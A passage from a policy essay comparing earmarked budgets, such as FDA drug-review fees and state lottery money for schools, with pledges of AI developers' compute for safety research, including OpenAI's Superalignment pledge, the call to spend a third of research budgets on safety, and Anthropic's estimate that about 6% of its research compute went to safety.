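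The industry as a whole has more leverage. The fee law lasts five years, and American Action Forum's *Primer* describes each renewal as a negotiated agreement that pairs fees with performance goals. The current law expires on 30 September 2027. BIO (2026), the trade association for biotechnology companies, points out that without a renewal, FDA would lose its authority to collect the fees. The agency would then have to find more than three quarters of its review budget elsewhere or lay off staff.

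### Review deadlines and drug safety

In exchange for the fees, FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* (2008). No law requires the agency to meet the deadline for an individual drug, but Congress considers the agency's record when it renews the fees.

Reviews became faster. American Action Forum credits the successive agreements with shorter and more predictable reviews. BIO, whose members pay the fees and profit from early approval, claims that the agreements largely eliminated the "drug lag", the delay before new medicines reached American patients. Comparing review times before and after 1992 cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the extra staff, because the same agreements introduced both. *The Complications of Controlling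 Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that decisions in a dataset of FDA approvals clustered just before the deadlines, which is more direct evidence that deadlines affect timing.

Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, had already investigated whether these last-minute decisions were worse. His team's first study, published in March 2008, compared 97 drugs that FDA approved within two months of the deadline with 216 others, all approved between 1993 and 2004. The researchers counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American label. Of the drugs approved near the deadline, 14% had such problems, compared with 3% of the others, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

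FDA found errors in the data. Carpenter acknowledged them in July 2008 and released his raw data, but argued that FDA's own records also contained mistakes. The corrected rates were 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others, a smaller gap but still a large one. It rested on few cases, about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second.

These figures do not show that deadlines caused the problems. A drug with puzzling trial results takes longer to review, so it is more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more likely to prove dangerous whatever the timetable. Janet Woodcock, then FDA's drug chief, said in CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, criticised the 2012 study for clear data errors and for leaving out obvious factors that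 could explain the association.

Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, instead compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 Act and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. This is evidence against a large general decline in safety, but it does not contradict Carpenter's finding. Extra staff could have improved most reviews while deadlines made a minority worse, leaving the average almost unchanged. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, worked on both of the critical papers, so neither is fully independent of the agency.

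The disagreement is mostly about the deadlines, and a fee scheme could work without them. According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter's team argued that relying more on staff and less on deadlines would keep reviews equally efficient without the added risk. Companies might object to paying without a promise of a quick review, because a drug earns nothing while it waits for approval.

### The rule that keeps public money in place

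Congress also attached conditions to keep the fees from replacing taxpayers' money. FDA may collect no more than annual spending laws allow. Two further conditions work as maintenance-of-effort rules, which require the government to keep up its own spending. Both use 1997 levels as the baseline, adjusted only for consumer prices.

| Public money, excluding fees ($ million) | 1997 | Minimum for 2025 | Actual in 2025 |
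|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's whole appropriation for salaries and expenses | 820 | 1,594 | 3,522 |
| Spending on human drug review | 148 | 288 | 399 |

If the agency-wide appropriation falls below its minimum, FDA has to refund the fees. That gives drug makers a reason to defend FDA's public funding, because a cut could leave too few staff to review their applications. No companies had a similar reason to defend funding for ELSI research.

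Neither minimum is very demanding. Congress could cut FDA's overall appropriation by more than half, or its contribution to drug review by $111 million, and still meet the relevant minimum. If it made the drug-review cut and fees filled the gap, fees would cover about 84% of the cost of drug review. The drug-review minimum also isn't adjusted for workload. Between 2021 and 2025, annual spending on drug review grew by $260 million, and fees paid for $250 million of the increase.

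The law also lists the activities FDA can count as drug review and excludes others, such as work on generic drugs. Staff in FDA's review centres have to record their hours by activity. This makes it harder to relabel other work as drug review than it would be to relabel it as AI safety research, which has no agreed list of activities.

Public spending on drug review has grown faster than prices since 1997, according to the figures. But nobody knows how much Congress would have spent if drug makers had paid nothing, so it is unclear how much the fees added to total funding. A legislature can meet a minimum spending requirement for decades while letting its own contribution grow more slowly than it otherwise would.

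### How much of an earmarked dollar is additional

State lotteries allow a better comparison because some American states reserve the profits for schools and others do not. In *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, Evans and Zhang (2007) used data on lottery states over time. Of the 38 states with lotteries, 16 earmarked the profits for primary and secondary education.

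They estimated that 50 to 70 cents of each earmarked dollar reached local school districts. The legislature offset the rest by giving schools less of its other money. The districts spent at least 80% of the lottery money that reached them on schools. Multiplying the two estimates gives at least 40 to 56 cents of extra school spending for each earmarked dollar.

Some of that increase would have happened without the earmark. Where lottery profits went into a state's general fund, each dollar raised school funding by about 30 cents, since states spend part of any new revenue on education. The earmark therefore added only 20 to 40 cents. It would be badly wrong either to report the full dollar as new money for schools or to dismiss the earmark as meaningless.

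Standard economic theory supports the critic. Novarro (2002), in *Does Earmarking Matter?*, points out that states spend far more on education than their lotteries raise, so a legislature can obey the earmark and still divide its total budget as it likes. Yet she found that a dollar earmarked for education raised school spending by about 36 cents more than a dollar without an earmark, which is within the range that Evans and Zhang's figures imply. Legislators apparently treat earmarked money differently even when they could legally offset it.

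The size of the effect is uncertain. *Economic Analysis of State Lotteries in the United States*, a thesis that also used panel data, put the increase at 60 to 80 cents for each earmarked dollar and 50 cents for each dollar in the general fund, so earmarking itself added only 10 to 30 cents. Other earmarks have done worse. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, examined 15 pairings of a tax with a purpose in 49 states over three years and found that only four clearly raised spending on the purpose.

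These studies measure what legislatures do with earmarked money when they already spend heavily on its purpose. ELSI research had almost no earlier funding to cut, so its 5% was much harder to offset. Drug review falls between these cases. It already had a public budget in 1992, but FDA can use the fees only if public spending stays above a minimum. An AI developer with a large safety team would be closer to the lottery states, and could offset much of any earmarked money by spending less of its own on safety.

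Part of a budget can shrink even when the total grows. In *Supplement or Supplant?*, Bell, Wehde and Stucky studied lottery money for universities, using 20 years of data from all 50 states. Overall appropriations rose slightly and scholarships for high-achieving students rose a lot, but need-based aid fell. Brookings' *Who wins and who loses when states earmark lottery revenue* notes that universities have few safeguards like those that protect federal money for poorer schools. A minimum for total university funding would not have prevented the cut in need-based aid, because the total went up.

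## OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised a fifth of its compute to research on controlling future AI systems. This is the best-known set-aside inside an AI company. Congress wrote the genome programme's 5% share into law, and FDA reports to Congress on the fees it collects, but OpenAI's pledge had no such backing. The company made it voluntarily in a blog post, and people still disagree about how much it promised and to whom.

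### The July 2023 announcement

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team was to work on *superintelligence*, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Developers train current models partly by having people judge their answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once people could no longer tell good answers from bad ones.

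The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on a large scale. To check the method, the team would search models for bad behaviour and for warning signs in their internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose and see whether its tests caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems.

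OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this effort. The words "to date" seem to limit the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had or had contracted for in July 2023. But "over the next four years" could describe either when OpenAI would use the compute or when it would acquire it. Reporters read it both ways. The South China Morning Post dropped "to date" and wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* took it to mean a fifth of "today's" computing power. Leike's comment on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), did not clarify which reading was correct.

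In the announcement, OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it did not promise all of the 20% to one team. It also said the team's work was in addition to its existing work on the safety of current models and on risks such as misuse and disinformation. On a natural reading, that existing work would not count towards the 20%.

AIwire reported that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined the new one. Even if OpenAI had delivered all the compute it promised, some of it would therefore have replaced what those researchers were already using, rather than adding to it.

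### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

A few days later, Kahn (2024) reported in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had never kept the pledge. About six unnamed people familiar with the team told him its compute never came close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got its compute through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told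 the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source told Kahn the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back after staff rebelled. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

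In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The Newyorker, in passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, that the team had received far less compute than OpenAI pledged. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said that it received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. If so, the team's share of OpenAI's computing power was even smaller than its share of the chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. thezvi quotes no reply from OpenAI on the 1% to 2% figure.

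Almost all of this comes from members of the team or people close to it, most of them anonymous, and the two articles may share some sources. Many of Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or shares in the company. The sources for both articles would know what the team asked for and received, and Leike's public complaint supports their account. They are less likely to have known how much compute OpenAI used for safety elsewhere, which the company's later defence depends on.

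### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On 22 July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). They first asked whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it was taking, and if not, what percentage it was dedicating.

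Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company was upholding the commitment, which he said had "always" been meant for safety efforts across the company and not for a specific team. The senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, so OpenAI did not have to give one. Altman repeated the company's position the next day in a post that NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* reproduces.

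The pledge changed a little each time someone restated it.

| Statement | A fifth of what | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | Compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| The senators' question, July 2024 | OpenAI's computing resources | AI safety research | None given |
| Kwon's reply, July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety across the company | "Multi-year" |
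| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

Kwon's answer still limited the pledge to compute already secured, but that limit is easy to miss. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported it as a promise of 20% of "its computing resources", which sounds much larger. The pledge's purpose had also widened from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. OpenAI was right that it had never pledged the compute to a single team, but the 2023 announcement does not support counting all its safety work toward the 20%.

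### How the wording decides the size

If OpenAI had an amount C of compute in the first year and the amount doubled each year after that, the total over four years would be C + 2C + 4C + 8C = 15C. This growth rate is invented for illustration.

Under the most generous reading of the pledge, safety research gets a fifth of each year's compute, or 3C over four years. Under a narrower reading, it gets a fifth of the chips OpenAI had in 2023 for all four years, which comes to 0.2C a year, or 0.8C in total. Under the narrowest, it gets a fifth of a single year's compute spread over four years, or 0.2C in total. The table also includes a case in which compute quadruples every year, bringing OpenAI's total supply over the four years to 85C.

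| Reading of the pledge | Share of four years' supply, doubling | Share of four years' supply, quadrupling | Share of the first year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's supply | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, used in all four years | 5.3% | 0.9% | 20% |
| A fifth of one year's supply, spread evenly over four years | 1.3% | 0.2% | 5% |

If compute doubles each year, the most generous reading of the pledge provides fifteen times as much compute as the narrowest. Someone who hears "20% of compute" will probably think of the first row, but the words "secured to date" fit the other two rows better.

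Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's compute drew 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Newer chips also do more work for the same power. Taking this into account, Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. A fifth of the 2023 capacity, or 0.04 gigawatts, was about 2% of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025.

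These figures are only a rough guide to the pledge. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats Friar's figures as capacity at the end of each year, so OpenAI probably had less than 0.2 gigawatts running in July 2023. It may have "secured" much more, however, because OpenAI uses that word for capacity that does not exist yet. Its *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes a January 2025 commitment to "securing" 10 gigawatts by 2029.

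The team's reported share of 1% to 2% fell short of every reading in the table, although it was close to the 1.3% for the narrowest one. That 1.3% is an average over four years, and the team existed only in the first, when an even schedule required 5%. Growth within that year would lower the requirement, but only to a little under 3% even if compute tripled.

One of Kahn's sources complained that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI could still keep the pledge only on the last schedule, which gives it until July 2027 to deliver, so nobody can yet show that it broke its word. It could also now meet the narrowest reading of the pledge with a very small part of its current capacity.

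### Whether priorities and needs had changed

The best defence of providing most of the compute late is that OpenAI originally planned to build an automated researcher first and run it on a large scale afterwards. A new team of about 25 people may also have been unable to make good use of a fifth of the company's chips in its first months.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, offered a different defence in their May 2024 reply to Leike. They put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe. This is a respectable view about research, since experiments on real models can reveal problems that researchers would not have predicted. The 2023 announcement had also warned that the team's priorities would "evolve substantially".

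Neither defence explains the refusals very well. A team that did not yet need the compute would not have kept asking for it. If OpenAI had come to prefer another kind of safety work, it could have kept total safety compute at the promised level while giving the team less. OpenAI could support that explanation by publishing the total, but Kwon gave only an assurance in the letter. It is also unclear whether OpenAI moved the team's work elsewhere. Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher at the company, testified at a trial in May 2026 that OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 it was dissolving her AGI Readiness team too (Mendocino Voice, 2026). She said that OpenAI let the staff look for other jobs in the company, but that she found none that would let her do the work she wanted.

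According to The New Yorker, Murati told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If she was right, the failure was not caused by changed priorities or anything else that happened after the July 2023 pledge.

The remaining defence is that OpenAI needed the chips for its customers. A lawyer cross-examining Campbell asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, and Friar calls compute "the scarcest resource in AI". Friar argues that more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. On her figures, OpenAI earned around $10 billion a year for each gigawatt, so a fifth of its capacity would correspond to about $400 million a year in 2023 and almost $4 billion in 2025. These are crude estimates of the opportunity cost, because OpenAI also uses compute for research and its revenue depends on more than compute.

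OpenAI pledged a fifth of its 2023 stock of compute, which was a fixed amount, and its capacity tripled the following year. Scarcity is therefore a weaker excuse for failing to deliver than it would be if OpenAI had promised a fifth of every year's supply. Leike told The New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool", so some researchers may have stayed because of compute that OpenAI never delivered.

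### What would make such a pledge checkable

A better-drafted promise might commit OpenAI to use at least 20% of its research chip-hours for projects on a published list in every quarter until June 2027. A named executive would answer to the board for meeting that share, and an outside auditor would check the usage records and publish the result.

The pledged share is taken from a total measured in chip-hours. How that total is defined determines whether the pledge covers chips OpenAI has contracted for or only those it is running, and whether it includes the compute that serves customers. The unit should also allow for the age of the chips, or a company could meet its target with old hardware that is in little demand. A company worried that its commitment would grow with its total compute could instead promise a fixed number of chip-hours, which would also be easier to check.

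The quarterly minimum prevents the company from leaving the whole commitment until the final year. It would also have exposed the problem by the autumn of 2023, when Sutskever was still at OpenAI and could argue about it.

A published list matters because a company with a broad definition of safety can count much of its ordinary operating cost as safety spending. In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a monitoring system for its riskiest work, which adds about 20% to the compute used by whatever it covers, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring therefore takes about a sixth of the combined total (20 of every 120 units). It may well prevent serious harm, but if OpenAI monitored all its work this way and counted the monitoring as safety, it would be most of the way to 20% without doing any of the superintelligence research it promised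 in 2023.

The executive responsible for a pledge like this must control the compute budget. Sutskever and Leike led the Superalignment team, but other managers decided each quarter how much compute it would get. The team therefore had to request compute through the ordinary budget process, even though OpenAI had publicly presented it as set aside.

Outsiders cannot determine from public information what share of its compute OpenAI devotes to safety. Epoch AI had to use press reports and its own calculations of training costs to estimate how OpenAI divided its 2024 compute spending. An auditor could publish the safety share without revealing the total, which would protect most of the information OpenAI would want to keep from competitors.

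In November 2026 OpenAI announced *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, in which four outside organisations examine its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-like access Altman pledged that September. The first assessments cover how models behave and whether safeguards work, not how much compute safety researchers receive. One of the four, Apollo Research, may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An auditor of compute allocation working under the same terms would need the usage records, because interviews like those Kahn relied on would not be enough.

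## The call for one third of research budgets, and what developers spend

Three months after OpenAI promised 20% of its own chips to safety research, a group of researchers called on both companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has since reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026.

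### What the researchers asked for

The proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the best-known AI researchers, and 22 other academics and experts. They released it in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024.

The 2023 version addressed "companies and governments", as VentureBeat reported at the time. The revised version addresses "major tech companies and public funders", which seems to leave out small developers. In both versions, at least one third of the AI research and development budget should go to safety and "ethical use".

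The revised paper's proposal covers two kinds of research. The first would make AI systems reliably safe, including work on overseeing models that can produce false but convincing answers, making models behave predictably in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and reducing bias. The second would help people manage systems that may still be unsafe, through tests for dangerous abilities, tests of whether a model is inclined to use them, broader risk assessment, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. This is a much wider field than alignment research. A company that sells protection against AI-assisted hacking, for example, could probably count some of its ordinary product development as safety research.

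Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for spending more. They estimate that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. They argue that making models bigger will not solve the problems they list, and that some kinds of unreliability get worse as models grow. They also expect that, until someone finds good safety methods, careful developers will have to either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind rivals who accept that risk. They think being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early.

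The call for one third of research budgets is a request with no deadline, auditor or penalty. It would become a set-aside if governments made it compulsory. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, contains no similar commitment. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the accord provides for internal controls and independent auditors but sets no amount of compute for safety research.

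### Why a third, and whether anyone could spend it

Bengio and colleagues justify the one-third figure with the words "given the stakes" and by describing it as comparable to what companies and funders spend on capabilities, but they don't show a calculation. The comparison is loose, because if the rest of the budget goes to capability research, safety receives only half as much as capabilities. The two would be equal only if the remaining third went to something else, such as product development.

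The same reasons would also support a quarter or a half. Defenders of one third can reply that nobody can calculate the best share, and that current spending is so low that the direction is clear anyway. That is a good reason for a large increase, but it doesn't establish where the increase should stop, which matters if each extra unit of compute achieves less than the one before. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, includes such diminishing returns in a model of how a developer divides its compute. He assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the other half grows with the square root of the share of compute spent on safety. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% then raises the rate of learning by about a fifth. Raising it from 5% to a third takes nearly seven times the compute and increases learning by about 80%. Gan assumed this curve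 and did not measure it, so the true returns could be much better or worse, and defending an exact fraction would require measuring them.

Another objection is that there are too few people to spend the money well. Anthropic told prospective investors in a draft share prospectus that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A laboratory that had to multiply its safety budget within a year might fund weak projects or relabel existing ones. Bengio and colleagues themselves say they do not know whether technical work can solve the hardest problems in time.

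They also suggest ways of paying that do not depend on existing teams, such as prizes and *advance market commitments*, which are promises to buy a product if someone manages to develop it. Both pay only for success. Testing and cyber defence could also employ engineers who have never done alignment research. Two further remedies come from the genome programme, where NIH raised its share in steps and Congress allowed an exception for years with too few good proposals. The shortage of researchers is therefore a strong argument for phasing in a third over several years, but it would rule out the proposal only if it were permanent.

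The lack of an agreed definition is a harder problem. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of papers from developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, covers research on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accidents. It excludes fixes for systems already in use and "systemic" safety, which deals with the settings where people use AI. Bengio and colleagues' list of safety research includes bias and society's defences against attack. A company could therefore spend a third of its research budget on the topics in their list but fall well short of a third under the review's narrower definition.

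A legislature could settle this by writing a list of activities into law, as Congress did for drug review. Officials would still face borderline cases, because some safety research also improves capabilities, and a list would not control how a company divided its money among the listed activities. The 2024 review found nine company papers on safety evaluations, three on making models honest, two on designing systems to be safe from the start, and none on the risks of several AI systems interacting. A developer could spend a third of its research budget on safety evaluations and nothing on the risks of interacting systems. The review suggests that other funders should back different approaches from those the companies favour.

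Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, argued in 2023 that current risks did not call for such urgent measures, according to VentureBeat. If he is right, a third of research budgets is far too much, however that share is defined.

### Anthropic's estimate for one week

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things that developers could measure and publish: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee those systems, and how the company divides its compute. For the third, Anthropic examined its own compute use between 13 and 20 July. The dates come from *אנתרופיק מציגה* in the Israeli newspaper Globes.

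Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the compute used for AI research went to safety. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself, which is only part of the research covered by the 6% figure. If AI-run research used a quarter of all research compute, for example, the safety share of the remaining three quarters was about 4%.

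Anthropic calls these figures conservative. It counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally, a strict way to handle capability spillover. Compute also understates safety work that depends mainly on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

The figure could also be too high or too low. It covers only one week, and the other shares can all change when one of the company's largest training runs starts or stops. The classification relied on what Gan describes as best-effort labels, and Anthropic's own staff or systems had to decide which projects counted as safety. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor measurements of this kind. That would go further than the first assessments at OpenAI, which do not cover compute allocation.

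If the week was typical, however, and the same 6% applied to the whole research budget, a developer with a budget of 100 units would spend 6 on safety and 94 on everything else. It could raise the safety share to a third in two ways.

| | Now | Same total | Other research protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6 | 33.3 | 47 |
| Other research | 94 | 66.7 | 94 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 141 |

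If its total research budget stayed fixed, the developer would have to cut its other research by 29%. To avoid those cuts, it would have to increase the total by 41% and raise safety spending to nearly eight times its present level. Either approach would meet the request from Bengio and colleagues, who specify safety's share of the budget but not the budget's size. A profit-seeking company might also respond by shrinking the total.

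### What the company accounts add

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before selling shares to the public. According to The Indian Express, the draft reviewed by Reuters did not disclose how much the company had spent on safety research. The draft said that the returns on Anthropic's safety investments were unclear.

The S-1 does help to show how large the research budget is. Gan reports from its financial statements that compute for paying customers was at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users of Claude. Total spending on compute and infrastructure also rose, from $7.3 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO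 prospectus*, to $8.95 billion in the first six months of 2026 alone, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

If 73% of the $8.95 billion was research compute, research compute cost about $6.5 billion for the half year. Safety's 6% of that would be about $390 million, and a third would be about $2.2 billion. These estimates are rough because they apply a share from one week in July to spending from January to June. Counting free users and internal use as research makes them too high, but the 73% is a minimum, which could make them too low. Safety compute probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars over the six months, and raising it to a third would have cost well over a billion more.

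Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026.

| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for running models | 28% | 12% | 3% |
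| Staff and other costs | 30% | 43% | 38% |

The breakdown doesn't list safety spending separately, so it can't be used to tell whether any of the three companies spends close to a third of its research budget on safety. It also shows that if each company devoted the same share of its research compute to safety, that compute would make up very different shares of their total spending.

Epoch AI based its Anthropic column on press reports, which can be partly checked against later filings. It put running models at about 40% of Anthropic's compute spending, close to the S-1's upper limit of 38% for serving paying customers. It estimated total expenses at $9.7 billion, but the draft prospectus gave revenue of about $4.6 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, which implies expenses of about $12.7 billion. Part of the gap is probably because Epoch AI used a projected loss that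 left out depreciation. On the filed figures, compute was about 58% of Anthropic's expenses, rather than the 70% Epoch AI estimated.

Better accounts would not automatically reveal the share spent on safety. Anthropic says in its S-1, as quoted by Gan, that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Its financial records do not separate out safety work, so an auditor who wanted a full year's figure would need Anthropic to start labelling its work consistently.

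### Why compute, staff, money and papers disagree

Even a developer with perfect records would have several figures for the share of its research that goes to safety, depending on the measure. The invented developer below spends 70 units a year on research compute and 30 on research staff. Its safety teams use little compute but make up a fifth of the research staff, and they publish more freely than their colleagues.

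| Measure | Whole research effort | Safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70 units | 4.2 units | 6% |
| Staff | 30 units | 6 units | 20% |
| All research money | 100 units | 10.2 units | 10.2% |
| Publications | 50 papers | 20 papers | 40% |

This developer could truthfully report any figure from 6% to 40%. Bengio and colleagues refer to budgets, so the relevant share is 10.2%. Compute takes up most of the budget, so hiring alone could hardly raise safety's share to a third. If safety's share of compute stayed at 6% and the total budget did not change, safety would need 29.1 of the 30 units spent on staff, leaving almost nobody for other work. Spending a third of a modern AI research budget on safety therefore has to include spending a lot on compute.

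Publications are the easiest measure for outsiders to collect and probably the least reliable. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke gathered 59 blog posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, the most recent from 2025. An AI model estimated from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, and Finke rounded each estimate to yes or no. He then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications changed over time.

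The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. The fall is surprising because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, and Finke concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023. Readers pointed out three problems with the count. It left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, so Anthropic's share looks too low. Developers rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so every company's share looks too high. Google DeepMind also publishes a great deal of natural science, which lowers its share. Finke himself warned that a blog post at one company may represent far more work than a post at another.

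The same difficulty affects the 1% to 3% figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. It is safety's share of all AI publications, including those from universities, so it describes the research field better than it describes any company's budget. It is good evidence that safety was a small subject, but it cannot be the baseline for measuring whether developers have moved towards a third.

### Engineers moved after the summer of 2026

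After the security incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and gave up whatever they would have built for customers. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* gives the company's headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, so the move involved nearly 3% of its staff.

It is unclear how much of this was safety research. Better security may stop someone from stealing a dangerous model or stop an AI agent from getting into other systems, but reliability work often just keeps a service running, and privacy work protects customers' data. Bengio and colleagues want developers to have strong security, but they list it among the rules governments should impose, separately from the research that the third would fund. Most of the 150 engineers' work might therefore not count toward the third. Still, the move shows that a developer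 can redirect a sizeable group of engineers within weeks or months when it thinks the need is urgent, which weakens the argument that nobody is available.

Developers also bear safety costs that aren't counted in the share of their budgets spent on safety. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. Gan reports that the S-1 also says the company has postponed releases and limited access to some models so that its safety measures could keep up. A delay can cost more in lost sales than a large research team. thezvi thinks the S-1 plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety, which would be understandable in a document written for investors.

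### How far away a third is

Safety's share of research compute would have to rise more than fivefold to reach one third, based on the only measurement described here that covers all of a developer's research compute. Even if the true amount of safety compute were double what Anthropic counted under its strict rule, the share would be 12%, still far below a third. Safety's share of research money could be higher than its share of compute, as it is for the invented developer, but Anthropic has not published the staff figures needed to calculate it.

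Anthropic's 6% can't be compared directly with the 1% to 2% that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received. The OpenAI figure covers one team and is a share of the company's total compute, while Anthropic's covers all its safety work and is a share of research compute only. If research took 73% of Anthropic's compute, the 6% would be about 4.4% of its total compute, the same base as OpenAI's figure, but that figure would still leave out OpenAI's other safety work.

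Research can also become a smaller part of a company's spending while the required fraction stays the same. Gan cites Epoch AI estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. A third of research compute would have been about 25% of the company's compute spending in the first year and about 17% in the second. OpenAI could have kept to a third in both years while a growing share of its compute went to serving customers, which the rule doesn't cover.

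Whether a government meets the one-third target depends on which budget is counted. NIST's request for 2027 would give CAISI $27 million of the $73 million for AI, or 37%. But much of CAISI's work is not safety research, and $27 million would be a much smaller share of all federal spending on AI research.

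## Taking compute from customers or from capability research

If a developer's total compute is fixed, any extra compute for safety research has to come from something else. The main options are capability research and the customers who use the developer's models. OpenAI's pledge did not specify which would get less, and its managers decided one request at a time. One work from 2026 proposes a rule for choosing between them, and another models what is lost by taking compute from each.

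### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress and wants to slow its most dangerous stage. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026, suggests several measures. One would require each leading American developer to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. This would leave at most 5% for capability research. The group gives the two minimums as examples and expects a government to adjust them.

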